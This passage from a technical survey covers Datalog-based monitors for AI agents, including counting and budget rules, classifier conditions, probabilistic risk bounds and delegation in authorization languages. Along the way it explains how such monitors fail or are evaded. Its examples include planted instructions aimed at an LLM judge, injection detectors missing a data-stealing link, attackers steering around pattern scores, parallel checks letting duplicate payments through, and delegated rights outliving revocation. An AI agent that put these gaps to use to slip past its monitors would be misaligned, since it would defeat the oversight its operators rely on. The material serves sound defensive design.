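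A strict default doesn't help in the last case, because the allow rule matches, and neither does moving the condition into a deny rule, `Deny(a) :- Revoked(a)`. The policy's author can limit the damage by making approvals expire. Kekatos and colleagues tested a policy that required consent from the past 24 hours for a data export, using a log they wrote themselves. The check passed when the consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old.

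Five general rules by Kekatos and colleagues require prior approval for an action. AgentDojo's runs record no approvals, so whether these rules fired depended only on the type of action. They fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs.

### Two payments that exclude each other

Late facts can mislead a monitor even when the policy itself is sound. Some policies have no clear answer even when every fact is present. Suppose two agents receive the same invoice and propose payments p1 and p2 at the same time. The author wants only one to go through:

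```
allow(A) :- candidate(A), same_invoice(A, B), not allow(B).
```

Here `same_invoice` relates p1 and p2 to each other, so the rule allows each payment unless it allows the other. Since `allow` depends on its own negation, the rule cannot be stratified. Allowing either payment alone is consistent with the rule, but the policy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. SecPAL, an older authorization language, avoids such loops by permitting negation only in queries.

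Well-founded semantics accepts such rules by adding a third value, "undefined". It narrows down the answer from above and below:

1. Assume that no payment is allowed. The rule then allows both, so at most p1 and p2 can be allowed.
2. Assume that both are allowed. The rule then allows neither, so no payment is certain to be allowed.
3. Repeat with the new estimates until they stop changing. Here they don't change, so both payments are undefined.

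If the monitor blocks undefined actions, nobody pays the invoice. But if another rule allowed p1 outright, perhaps because its agent is responsible for that vendor, p1 would be true and p2 false. A stratified engine would still reject the policy, because stratification depends on how the rules refer to each other, not on the facts of a particular run.

The author can avoid the loop by referring to what has already happened:

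```
deny(A) :- candidate(A), same_invoice(A, B), output(O, B).
```

This rule blocks a payment if another payment of the same invoice has already run. It needs no negation, but it works only if the monitor handles the payments one at a time. If two workers check p1 and p2 in parallel, neither finds an earlier payment, and both payments go through. FORGE's sequence numbers don't prevent this, because neither payment is in the other's history. Hellerstein calls an irrevocable choice between incompatible outcomes a commitment, and says systems can enforce one with locks or consensus protocols. The monitor could lock the invoice number before checking a payment and release the lock once the trace contains the payment's output.

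## Counting, budgets and time limits

Many policies depend on counts or totals: at most three virtual machines, no more than five retries, two approvals from different people, or a cap of $1,000 per session. A lock can't enforce these limits by itself. For example, a lock on the invoice number stops two agents from paying the same invoice, but one agent can still pay twenty different ones.

A number inside the candidate action is easy to check. For example, one of the airline rules in FORGE denies a booking with more than zero bags if the customer never asked for any, and checking the bag count takes a single comparison. A number that describes a group of events is harder to check.

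### Naming every event

If the limit is small and fixed, a rule can name each event. Let `vm(E, P)` mean that the event E at position P allocates a virtual machine. This rule enforces a limit of three within one session:

```
violation(D) :-
    vm(A, P1), vm(B, P2), vm(C, P3), vm(D, P4),
    P1 < P2, P2 < P3, P3 < P4.
```

It's easy to be off by one when counting retries. Five retries mean six calls, so a rule that allows five retries must match seven calls before it fires. A rule in Invariant Labs' *Loop Detection* is titled "3 retries of check_status" but matches three calls, so it fires on the second retry.

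For two approvals, the people must differ as well as the events:

```
approved_twice(Y) :- approves(X, Y), sent_by(X, P),
                     approves(Z, Y), sent_by(Z, R), P != R.
```

This approach fails if the limit is itself data, such as a table that gives each team its own number of machines. An administrator can change 3 to 12 in the table, but the rule still has four variables. Sums are even harder to handle this way, because no fixed number of variables covers every case. Two payments of $600 break a $1,000 cap, and so do two hundred payments of $6. Recursive rules can count along a trace, as they did for odd and even, but built-in functions are much easier to use.

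### Totals for groups

An aggregate is a function that turns a collection of values into one value, such as a count, sum, minimum, maximum or average. Ross and Sagiv, in *Monotonic Aggregation in Deductive Databases*, write it as a condition in a rule's body:

C = F E : p(X₁, ..., Xₙ, Y₁, ..., Yₘ, E)

The function F combines the values of E into the result C. The X variables, which also appear elsewhere in the rule, define the groups, while the Y variables appear only inside the aggregate. In a table of students, courses and grades, grouping by student gives each student's average grade, and grouping by course gives each course's average.

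For the spending cap, let `payment(E, V)` mean that E pays amount V, and let it cover the candidate action and the payments that have already gone through:

```
spent(A, T)  :- candidate(A), event(A, S, P),
                T = sum V : { payment(E, V), event(E, S, Q), Q <= P }.
violation(A) :- spent(A, T), T > 1000.
```

Suppose the agent has made three payments and proposes a fourth. The last column shows what happens if the author first collects the amounts with `paid(V) :- payment(E, V)` and then adds up `paid`:

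| Payment | Amount | Sum over events | Sum over `paid` |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| second | $350 | $550 | $550 |
| third | $200 | $750 | $550 |
| candidate | $300 | $1,050 | $850 |

Without the event identifier, the two payments of $200 become one fact in `paid`, and the fourth payment passes. The stored facts are correct, so the error is entirely in the rule. Ross and Sagiv point out that such sums behave strangely, because the total can fall when a value rises. For example, the values 3 and 2 give 5, but raising the 2 to 3 lowers the total to 3. They avoid this by requiring the other columns of a row to determine its amount, and by aggregating over a multiset, which keeps duplicates.

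Joins can cause the opposite error. If the condition inside the sum also includes `approves(X, E)`, a payment with two approvals matches twice, so the sum includes its amount twice.

For approvals, removing duplicates is useful, because a manager who approves twice is still one person:

```
approver(Y, P) :- approves(X, Y), sent_by(X, P).
violation(Y)   :- call(Y, wire_transfer),
                  N = count : { approver(Y, P) }, N < 2.
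```

This rule's result depends on how the engine handles empty groups. Ross and Sagiv define one kind of aggregate that returns zero for an empty group and another, closer to SQL, that makes the condition false. With the second kind, the rule would block a transfer with one approval but allow a transfer with none. The first kind is safe only if another condition binds Y, as `call(Y, wire_transfer)` does here.

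Soufflé, the Datalog engine that FORGE uses, also rejects a rule that finds both the lowest age in a table and the name of the person with that age. Under Ross and Sagiv's definition, a name in the head of the rule would define a group, so the rule would return everybody with their own age. To find the event with the largest payment, an author therefore computes the maximum in one rule and looks up the matching event in another. Soufflé also forbids an aggregate inside another aggregate, so finding the day with the highest spending takes separate rules for the daily totals and their maximum.

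### When the engine can add up

Suppose the cap applies only to payments that depend on untrusted text. The engine derives `tainted` over several rounds. If it added up the tainted payments after the second round, it might find only one of three and permit an action that breaks the cap. Zucker explains in *Aggregates, Lattices, and Subsumption* that engines traditionally compute an aggregate after the underlying relation has reached its fixed point, which makes aggregation "a relative of negation". The same level numbers work for both negation and aggregation. According to Logtalk's *datalog* documentation, its Datalog library allows counts, sums, minima and maxima only over relations from lower levels.

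A natural way of writing a budget breaks this restriction:

```
allow(A) :- candidate(A), payment(A, V),
            T = sum W : { allow(B), payment(B, W), B != A },
            T + V <= 1000.
```

The rule allows a payment if it fits in the budget alongside the other allowed payments. With two candidates of $600 each, it could allow either one but not both, which is the same flaw as in the rule for two payments of one invoice. Ross and Sagiv show the same problem with counts in a four-rule program that has two minimal models. The earlier `spent` rule avoids this circularity by adding up payments that have gone through, though parallel monitors would again need a lock.

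Some recursion through a sum is harmless. Suppose an agent must not pay any company that a sanctioned firm controls. In an example that Ross and Sagiv take from earlier work, X controls Y if the shares in Y held by X, together with those held by companies X controls, come to more than half. Slightly shortened, their rules are:

```
stake(X, X, Y, N) :- shares(X, Y, N).
stake(X, Z, Y, N) :- controls(X, Z), shares(Z, Y, N).
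controls(X, Y)    :- T = sum N : { stake(X, Z, Y, N) }, T > 0.5.
```

Suppose Alpha owns 60% of Beta, and Alpha and Beta each own 30% of Gamma. The engine first derives that Alpha controls Beta. It then adds Beta's stake in Gamma to Alpha's, for a total of 60%, so Alpha controls Gamma too. Column Z keeps the two 30% stakes as separate facts. Without it, they would merge into one, and Gamma would look independent.

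The engine can safely use an unfinished total here because further stakes can only increase it, and the rule only tests whether it exceeds a threshold. Ross and Sagiv prove that a unique least model exists if the rules are monotone in this sense and the values form a complete lattice, an ordering in which every set of values has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Counts, maxima and sums of non-negative numbers qualify, as do minima if the order is reversed. An average qualifies only if the number of values is fixed, since otherwise one more low value can reduce it. A sum that includes refunds as negative amounts doesn't qualify.

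Researchers have worked on this problem since the early days of Datalog, and *Scaling-Up Reasoning and Advanced Analytics on BigData* (2018) still describes it as difficult. Logtalk's restriction is simpler to check, but it rules out the company example. A policy author using an engine with this restriction would have to compute the control relation elsewhere and load the result as facts.

### What Invariant's `count` counts

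Invariant's language has a `count` block with a minimum and an optional maximum. Invariant Labs use `count(min=3)` for a rule against allocating too many virtual machines. The rule fires on the third machine, so a policy that allows three needs `min=4`. The block counts events and doesn't add up amounts, so a spending cap would need a custom function.

A rule against repeated status checks uses both bounds. With the variables renamed, it is:

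```
raise "status check repeated" if:
    (first: ToolCall)
    first is tool:check_status
    count(min=2, max=10):
        first -> (later: ToolCall)
        later is tool:check_status
```

According to the documentation, the block holds if between 2 and 10 "different assignments" for the inner variable satisfy its conditions. The documentation also says that the rule won't fire after more than ten calls. These two statements conflict, because `first` can stand for any of the calls:

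| Status checks in the trace | Calls after the very first | Calls that can serve as `first` |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 1st |
| 11 | 10 | 1st to 9th |
| 12 | 11 | 2nd to 10th |
| 50 | 49 | 40th to 48th |

By the stated definition, the rule fires for three or more calls. The eleventh repetition, which is the twelfth call, only rules out the first call as a starting point. If the engine instead stopped firing after ten calls, the alarm would disappear just as the loop got worse. Either way, an author who wants to limit retries should leave out the maximum. The difference would not show up in a live monitor that blocks the third call, but it could matter on a stored trace.

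The documentation's example for this rule works only if the engine treats calls as "different" when they occur at different places in the trace. The example trace has three status checks, all with the call number "1" and no arguments, so an engine that compared their contents would find one call and no repetition.

### Totals that go back down

If a total can only grow, a rule that fires when the total reaches a minimum will keep firing. For example, once the agent has allocated a fourth machine, no later event can undo a violation of a three-machine limit. A rule that fires below a minimum, such as "fewer than two approvals", can stop firing when another approval arrives. A rule that fires on exactly two calls starts firing at the second call and stops at the third.

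A refund can hide a violation of a spending cap. If the agent spends $1,050 and later gets $200 back, a query over the session's final total returns $850 and reports no violation. The `spent` rule avoids this by summing only the amounts up to the candidate payment's position in the trace. In other policies, the total should fall. For instance, FORGE's limit on unscanned code blocks new edits only until a scan covers the old ones.

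### Time windows

With a timestamp for each event, a rule can treat time as an ordinary number. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, give an example policy that limits an agent to ten shell commands a minute. If `time(E, T)` gives the time in seconds, a Datalog version is:

```
recent(A, N) :- candidate(A), call(A, shell), time(A, T),
                N = count : { call(E, shell), time(E, U),
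                              T - 60 < U, U <= T }.
violation(A) :- recent(A, N), N > 10.
```

This window slides with each candidate call. A limit per calendar minute would be weaker, because an agent could run ten commands in the last second of one minute and ten more in the first second of the next. The rate limiter in ai-tool-guard's *Guards* also uses a sliding window. It discards timestamps older than the window and counts the rest. If another call would exceed the maximum, it either rejects the call or delays it until the count drops. It keeps a separate record for each tool, so an agent that alternates between two tools with similar effects gets two allowances.

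A time window that ends at a recorded event gives the same verdict whenever the query runs. If it ends at the current time instead, old calls drop out as time passes, so the same trace can violate the policy at noon and comply a minute later.

Metric temporal operators express such windows without explicit subtraction. They test whether something held at some point, or throughout, a given interval before or after the current moment. DatalogMTL adds these operators to Datalog and attaches a time interval to each fact. With `once` for "at some point in the past" and hours as the unit, a rule for consent that lasts a day could be written:

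```
fresh(U) :- once[0,24] consent(U).
```

If a user consents at 9:00 on Monday, the engine derives `fresh` for that user from 9:00 on Monday to 9:00 on Tuesday, and a data export is acceptable at any time in that period. The temporal operators don't count events, so a rate limit is still easiest to write with an aggregate. A recursive rule that makes a review due whenever one was due exactly 168 hours earlier derives a new fact for every future week, so plain round-by-round evaluation never finishes. Some older runtime monitors use metric first-order temporal logic, which has similar operators.

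FORGE has no built-in notion of time, and its graph records the order of events but not when they happened. A policy author could supply timestamps as extra facts or call an external function that reads the clock. Supplying timestamps is better for auditing, because a rule that reads the clock may give a different result when someone reruns it on the stored trace a week later.

### Budgets as settings

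Several permission layers offer budgets as settings, so users don't have to write aggregates. Sigdel and Baral's system has limits on calls, retries, cost and calls per minute. In their example record, a task has a budget of 40 calls, 120 units of cost and 60 seconds. The system updates its running state after each call and checks that state before the next one.

One study tested five levels of strictness in 225 runs with simulated tools, injected faults and unsafe calls. Adding budgets and argument limits to a plain list of permitted tools cut the number of calls from 3.344 times the necessary minimum to 1.689 times. It also blocked 59.7% of unsafe calls, while the list alone blocked none. But the task success rate fell from 35.6% to 13.3%. The budgets and argument limits were added together, so their effects can't be separated. The runs also replayed recorded calls without a language model,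 so no agent could respond to a refusal by trying something that used less of the budget, as a live agent might.

A rule that reads a ready-made counter relies on another program to keep the count correct. An example rule in ai-tool-guard's *policy engine* documentation requires human approval for any tool after three failures in a session. It reads the number of failures from information passed with the call and treats a missing number as zero, so if a developer forgets to pass the number, the agent can fail any number of times without triggering the rule. A rule that counted failures in the trace would not need this number, but the encoder would still have to record which calls failed.

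## Conditions decided by a classifier

Deciding whether a document contains personal data or a planted instruction often takes judgment, unlike computing a count or sum, which has an exact answer. Rule languages therefore let a condition call a function outside the logic to read the text and return an answer.

Invariant's language comes with a library of these functions. Invariant Labs document these among others:

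| Function | What it checks for | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `pii` | personal data, such as card numbers | a list of findings |
| `secrets` | access keys for GitHub, AWS, Azure or Slack | a list of key types |
| `prompt_injection` | planted instructions | true or false |
| `moderated` | hateful or harmful text | true if a score passes a threshold, 0.5 by default |
| `python_code` | imports and function calls in a program | a structured summary |
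| `llm` | anything the author asks | a language model's reply |

These functions differ a lot in reliability. `python_code` lists the functions that a program calls, which can be determined from the program's syntax. The result of `prompt_injection` is a guess, and Invariant Labs warns that classifier-based detection is "only a heuristic".

A published rule for using a language model as a judge, here with its names changed, shows how much can go wrong in one line:

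```
raise "judge reports planted instructions" if:
    (result: ToolOutput)
    llm(question + result.content) == "YES"
```

The judge model is prompted to answer YES or NO, but if it replies "Yes" or "YES.", the comparison fails and the rule does not fire. The prompt also contains the suspect text, so an attacker can write instructions for the judge as well as for the agent.

FORGE's rules call outside functions in the same way. In the OpenClaw deployment, the function `llm_check` uses a model to check whether an answer about someone's availability gives reasons as well as times. When a manager asked if Alex was free, the agent's first answer mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed client pitch. The rule blocked that answer, and FORGE instructed the agent to give only time windows, which it did in its second answer.

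### What the guarantee still covers

Once the detector returns its output, the rest of the evaluation is ordinary Datalog, with one correct result. But the guarantee covers only what the detector reports. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that if `llm_check` misses a cleverly worded medical detail, it causes a privacy breach. They have not measured how often this happens when someone is trying to fool the detector.

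In their coding example, the agent runs a security scanner as a tool and the policy reads the result from the trace, so the policy misses any flaw the scanner misses. A deterministic function can also give the wrong answer. The published rule accepts a scan if its output contains the string `PASS`. Read literally, it would also accept a failed scan that reported a hard-coded `PASSWORD`.

In 2024, Balunović and colleagues argued against relying on injection detectors by testing one from the company ProtectAI on five pieces of customer feedback. It got two wrong. It flagged a harmless comment that included a token, with a score of 0.9914, and it passed a comment that told the agent to put a data-stealing link in its summary, labeling it safe with a score of 0.5896. If the scores for the two labels add up to 1, the attack had an injection score of about 0.41, far below the harmless comment's.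 Adjusting the threshold can't fix a ranking error like this, because any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the harmless comment. The five texts were chosen to make a point, so they can't establish an error rate, and the detector is now old.

Where a detector appears in the policy also matters. The leak rule from the running example blocks an outside email after the agent has read a stranger's document and an internal file. Adding the condition `prompt_injection(doc.content)` to this rule would reduce false alarms, but an attacker who fooled the detector could then get the email through. Putting the detector in a separate rule can only add blocks, so the original rule still applies when the detector fails.

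### One answer per text

Soufflé requires an outside function to return the same value whenever it receives the same arguments. A call to a language model may not do so. Invariant's `llm` function has a default temperature of 0.2, and at any temperature above zero a model can vary its replies. Suppose one rule blocks a document if the model flags it, and another marks the document as clean if the model does not. If each rule calls the model separately, the engine could derive both results or neither.

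Open Policy Agent prevents this within a single evaluation. If a policy sends the same web request twice during one evaluation, it gets the same response both times. Open Policy Agent keeps responses between evaluations only if the policy's author turns on caching. Without caching, the same document could pass one check and fail the next.

A simple solution is to run the detector once, when the event arrives, and store the answer as a fact such as `flagged(e3)`. An auditor who reruns the rules later gets the same verdict, even if the detector has changed. Storing the answer also prevents an agent from resubmitting the same text until the detector accepts it, although a reworded text still gets a fresh judgment. The drawback is that later runs repeat any wrong answer. Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway* describes caching mainly as a way to save the time spent rerunning detectors at every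 step.

### Scores cut at a threshold

Many detectors produce a score, but a Datalog condition is either true or false, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. A rule on *invariant ai*, the download page for Invariant Labs' software, uses 0.7 for prompt injection. An example from Quarkus, a framework for Java applications, combines two scores to make fewer model calls. If the pattern-matching score is above 0.7, the policy blocks the text immediately. If it is above zero but no higher than 0.7, the policy gets a second score from a language model and applies the same cutoff. Text that matches no pattern scores zero and passes without a model call, so an attacker only has to avoid the patterns.

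Applying a threshold to each classifier result separately also ignores their combined probability. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) considers a policy that blocks a call to an outside service if any message that contributed to it contains confidential information. A classifier gives one message a probability of 0.45 and another 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, both messages count as harmless and the call goes ahead. But the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.70, and would be about 0.59 if the two were independent.

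An alternative is to attach probabilities to facts, carry them through the rules, and apply one threshold at the end. Palumbo and colleagues list this as a possible extension of FORGE.

### Why independence is unsafe to assume

Suppose a file passes through two redaction tools, and personal data leaks only if both miss it. The first tool fails with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. If the failures are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. But both tools may have trouble with the same things, such as names in an unusual spelling. In the worst case, the second tool misses everything that the first one misses:

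| Case | Independent failures | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| both tools fail | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| only the first fails | 0.08 | 0 |
| only the second fails | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| neither fails | 0.72 | 0.80 |

In both columns the first tool fails with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2, so testing each tool separately could not distinguish the two cases. Yet a leak is five times as likely in the worst case as when the failures are independent. It can't be more likely than that, because the probability that both tools fail can't exceed 0.1, the probability that the first one does.

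For "or", the worst case is instead that the two conditions never hold together. If an agent merges two files that are sensitive with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the result is sensitive with probability 0.28 under independence, but 0.3 in the worst case. A policy that mixes "and" with "or" therefore has no single worst correlation that its author could assume throughout.

Most earlier probabilistic versions of Datalog assume that inputs are independent. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) introduced Praline, a system that does not. In the paper's illustrative medical program, assuming independence gives a patient with chest pain a 0.07% probability of heart disease, while the correct range is 1.5% to 2.1%. Praline returns a range because the program specifies only some of the correlations, so several joint distributions are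 consistent with the program.

### From a trace to a worst case

Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. In their example, an agent redacts `a.txt`, joins the result to `b.txt`, copies the combined file and sends it to a vendor. The number before each stored fact is its probability:

```
0.9::sensitive(a).   0.2::sensitive(b).   0.1::redact_fail.
sensitive(i1)  :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
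sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(i1).
sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(res) :- sensitive(i2).
```

The redacted file `i1` is sensitive with probability at most 0.1, and the final file `res` is sensitive with probability at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If we assume independence, the probability for `res` is 0.272. A company that blocks transfers at 30% or more would block this one if it used the upper bound and allow it if it assumed independence.

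For longer runs, the method works as follows:

1. An engineer sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each uncertain fact. For a tool's failure rate, the upper bound comes from a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, which allows for the limited size of the test. A tool with no failures in 100 trials still gets an upper bound of about 3% at 95% confidence.
2. A modified version of Soufflé applies the rules to the trace and records every derivation of every fact.
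3. The monitor adds intermediate facts until each derived fact depends directly on at most two others.
4. It turns the logic into arithmetic, with true as 1 and false as 0. "A and B" becomes AB, and "A or B" becomes A + B − AB.
5. It searches for the joint distribution that fits all the bounds and makes a violation as likely as possible. This is called distributionally robust optimization.
6. It blocks the action if the resulting probability exceeds the threshold.

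Step 5 can be written exactly as a linear program with one variable for every combination of true and false facts. The six facts in the example have 64 combinations, but thirty facts would have more than a billion. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a semidefinite program, which tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Thirty facts then need 496 numbers, arranged in a symmetric matrix M. This matrix must be positive semidefinite, as it would be for any real probability distribution. If an author knows that two facts are independent, or positively or negatively correlated, the program can include that.

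Every real distribution that fits the bounds gives an allowed matrix, so the program's maximum can't be lower than the true worst case. It can be higher, because some allowed matrices match no distribution. For the two redaction tools, the constraints as published allow a joint failure probability of

0.1 × 0.2 + √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.14,

although the exact maximum is 0.1. An extra constraint that no pair may be more probable than either of its members would close this gap. The answer errs on the safe side either way, and the test results are close enough to exact that the implementation may include such a constraint.

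### Tests against three alternatives

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 runs of shell commands from Intercode-NL2Bash, 377 agent runs from ATBench, and six program-analysis tasks from Praline's benchmark. No data left the machine in the shell runs, so the researchers added a final sharing step to each. They compared the method with Praline, with Monte Carlo sampling that assumes independence, and with a deterministic engine that applies a cutoff to each fact. Every solver had 15 seconds per run.

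The table shows results for a risk threshold of 0.5. "Caught" is the share of actions above the threshold that the method blocked, and "justified" is the share of blocked actions that really were above it.

| Method | Intercode: caught / justified | ATBench: caught / justified | Program analysis: caught / justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
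| Praline | 100% / 97.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Monte Carlo | 70.2% / 100% | 91.9% / 100% | 81.0% / 100% |
| Cutoff on each fact | 70.2% / 100% | 95.0% / 100% | 14.3% / 100% |

The semidefinite program did slightly worse than Praline in one case, ATBench with a threshold of 0.8, where 98.3% of its blocks were justified, compared with 99.6% of Praline's. It took an average of 221 milliseconds on Intercode, compared with about 1 second for Praline, and 303 milliseconds on ATBench, compared with about 7 seconds. Praline was faster on the program-analysis tasks, taking 330 milliseconds compared with 1,927 for the semidefinite program.

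These percentages measure how closely each method reproduces the exact worst-case calculation, not how many leaks it would prevent. For the agent runs, Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the detector probabilities at random and counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case probability was above the threshold. They left out runs with more than twelve input facts and rules combined, because the exact calculation was infeasible for those runs, so the agent results provide little evidence about long runs.

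Besides independence, Monte Carlo did badly because in the main comparison it drew each fact's probability at random from between the two bounds, which makes a worst case less likely to appear. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues reran Intercode with the upper bounds, the share Monte Carlo caught rose from 60.0% to 95.8% at a threshold of 0.2, and from 70.2% to 83.0% at 0.5.

Assuming independence can also cause false alarms. In another Intercode test, sensitive files tended to occur together, so merging several of them was less risky than if they had been independent. With a threshold of 0.2 and all files positively correlated, only 60.6% of Monte Carlo's blocks were justified, compared with 98.2% for the semidefinite program, which could use the known correlation.

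### Choosing where to put the threshold

Applying a cutoff to each fact's score is fast and easy to check by hand, and it works well when scores are close to 0 or 1. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a related approach that compares a decision model's probability with a threshold and uses ordinary code to check facts about the tools' state. Carrying probabilities through the rules is most useful when one decision depends on several middling scores.

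The worst-case bound becomes less useful as a run grows. Suppose a policy blocks an email if any earlier message is confidential, and each message has a 2% chance of being confidential. After fifty messages, the upper bound on the chance of a block reaches 100%, because it must allow for the case where no two messages are confidential in the same run. If the messages were independent, the chance would still be about 64%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call the bound's drift toward 100% the method's main limitation. Known correlations can tighten the bound, but someone has to establish them. The method also needs a rule for how each tool passes on sensitive data, which is easy to write for a copy command and hard for a script that the agent has just written.

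*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) puts the uncertainty in the rules instead. Its conditions are true or false, but each rule has a weight learned from data, because a rule extracted from a policy document may be inaccurate or unimportant. The system compares how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the proposed action. On the paper's own benchmark, it found 90.1% of violated rules with a false positive rate of 4.8%. Breaking a rule counts against an action but doesn't necessarily block it, so this design suits guidelines better than absolute prohibitions.

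Attackers are a harder problem for any method that relies on measured error rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot influence when a tool fails, and they leave testing that assumption to others. The assumption is plausible for a classifier that labels a company's own files, but much less so for an injection detector, because the attacker writes its input. A detector that missed 3% of attacks in a test may miss every copy of an attack refined against it, yet the calculation would still use 3% as an upper bound.

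## Delegation rules from Datalog-based authorization languages

Whether an agent may use a company's payment tool follows from who authorized the agent and whether that person had the right to, so it shouldn't have to be estimated with a classifier. When one agent hands work to another, the answer can depend on several parties who vouch for one another. Security researchers worked on this problem for distributed systems in the 2000s, and many of the languages they designed are forms of Datalog.

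### Statements with a signature

A service can list its permitted users only if it knows who they are. *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2002) gives the example of a bookstore that offers a discount to students of a nearby university. The store doesn't know the students, and the university won't want to issue each student a separate permission for every shop in town. The store needs a single rule that anyone the university identifies as a student gets the discount.

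Binder, the language that DeTreville (2002), in *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language*, describes, can express this directly. Each party runs its own Datalog program and has a pair of cryptographic keys. It can sign a fact or a rule and send it to others as a certificate. The recipient's program stores the statement with the signer's key in front, followed by the word `says`. The statement then has no effect unless a local rule accepts it, and such a rule is a delegation:

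```
student(X) :- university says student(X).
```

Adding `says` to Datalog hardly changes the logic. DeTreville translates `university says student(X)` into a relation with one more column, `student(university, X)`, so an ordinary Datalog engine can evaluate it.

Certificates can also contain rules. When Binder imports a rule, it puts the signer's name in front of the head and every condition that doesn't already have a name. It refuses to import a rule whose head already has a name, so nobody can sign a statement on someone else's behalf.

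### A payment through two agents

Suppose Maria, who handles a company's invoices, authorizes an assistant agent to pay them, and the assistant passes the job to a helper agent. The payment service holds four statements:

```
m1:  maria says can(assistant, pay_invoice).
m2:  maria says can(X, pay_invoice) :-
         assistant says can(X, pay_invoice).
a1:  assistant says can(helper, pay_invoice).
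s1:  can(X, pay_invoice) :- maria says can(X, pay_invoice).
```

Only s1 is the service's own rule, and under it the service accepts Maria's statements about who may pay. With m2, Maria lets the assistant authorize others to pay. In round 1, the engine combines m2 with a1 and derives `maria says can(helper, pay_invoice)`. In round 2, it applies s1 to this fact and derives `can(helper, pay_invoice)`, so the helper may call the payment tool.

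Now suppose someone withdraws one of the signed statements:

| Withdrawn | Assistant may pay | Helper may pay |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | yes |
| a1 | yes | no |
| m2 | yes | no |
| m1 | no | yes |

The last row is a trap. Maria has dismissed the assistant, but its helper can still pay, because m2 doesn't depend on m1. The assistant could even appoint a new helper. Maria can prevent this by adding a condition to m2:

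```
m2:  maria says can(X, pay_invoice) :-
         assistant says can(X, pay_invoice),
         maria says can(assistant, pay_invoice).
```

Withdrawing m1 now stops both agents. The assistant can't regain its right by vouching for itself, because m2 would then depend on the fact it derives, and the least fixed point excludes such circular conclusions.

Binder is monotone, so a new certificate can add conclusions but can't withdraw existing statements. DeTreville considers this an advantage in a distributed system because a requester can't gain access by withholding a certificate. The requester can also assemble the derivation and send it with the request, so the service only has to check it.

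Revocation therefore needs a mechanism outside the logic, and DeTreville describes three options. Statements can expire, a rule can require a freshly issued statement for each use, or the service can look up whether a statement is still valid. In Maria's case, a one-hour expiry would let a dismissed assistant keep making payments for up to an hour. A lookup before each payment would stop the payments immediately, but it requires the lookup service to be available.

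### Limiting how far a right can travel

Maria may want the assistant to appoint helpers without letting those helpers appoint others. Binder can't enforce this, because the assistant can sign the rule `can(X, pay_invoice) :- helper says can(X, pay_invoice)`, and the service will then accept anyone the helper names. SD3, a Datalog-based language from 2001, is stricter. As DeTreville notes, its certificates can contain only facts, so the assistant would have to sign for each new agent itself.

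Li and colleagues' RT languages replace free-form rules with a few kinds of credential, each of which translates into safe Datalog without negation. One kind delegates to strangers based on their attributes, so a shop can accept student cards from any university that an accrediting board recognizes, without listing the universities. RT has no numerical limit on the length of a delegation chain.

One member of the family, RT^D, suits agents particularly well. A user can pass a process the capacity to act in one chosen role, and the process can pass it on:

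```
for_role(assistant, maria, payer) :- for_role(maria, maria, payer).
for_role(helper, maria, payer)    :- for_role(assistant, maria, payer).
```

The helper gets this one role and none of Maria's others. Her name stays in the second column however long the chain becomes, so an auditor can see whom the helper acted for. The helper also has less authority than a member of the role. If members may decide who else gets some right, the helper's statements about that right don't count.

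*Cassandra* (Becker and Sewell, 2004) added constraints, such as numerical comparisons, that the policy author can choose to fit the application. In one example, an administrator's role carries a number, and anyone who receives the role by delegation gets a smaller number, never below zero. A role that starts at 2 can therefore be handed on at most twice in a row. Another rule cancels everything a delegate has passed on when the delegate loses the role, which would have avoided the trap in the payment example.

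Becker and Sewell point out that constraints on sets are enough to encode NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, and that richer constraints can make queries undecidable. They identify a condition on constraints that guarantees termination.

SecPAL, which Becker, Fournet and Gordon, in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language* (2007), introduced, takes a simpler approach. It accepts almost any constraint but evaluates it only after all its variables have values. It also has a phrase for delegation, `can say`, with a subscript of 0 or ∞. In SecPAL, Maria's arrangement with a limit of $500 per payment could be:

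```
Service says Maria can say∞ x can pay up to v
Maria says Assistant can say0 x can pay up to v if v ≤ 500
Assistant says Helper can pay up to 300
```

The subscript 0 means that the assistant must state the right itself and can't delegate that decision. A policy author can permit one further step of delegation by nesting one `can say0` inside another.

Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum had already built depth limits into Delegation Logic, another extension of Datalog, but Becker and colleagues show how to get around them. The assistant can invent a new relation, such as "is an approved payer", and state that every approved payer can pay. It then delegates the decision about who is an approved payer, which Maria never restricted. SecPAL blocks this because the depth limit of 0 applies to the entire branch of the derivation, whatever the relations in it are called.

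A depth limit cannot stop the assistant from signing whatever the helper asks it to sign. A right could realistically spread this way if the assistant is a language model that reads the helper's messages.

### Negation in the query only

SecPAL separates assertions, which parties sign and exchange, from queries, which the service writes for itself. An assertion's conditions can negate constraints but not facts. For example, a condition can require that a file is not marked confidential, which is a test of known values and not of whether the engine could derive something. The assertions are therefore monotone, as in Binder.

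The service runs its query on the result, and the query may contain `not`:

```
may-pay(x):  Service says x can pay up to 300,
             not(Service says x is suspended)
```

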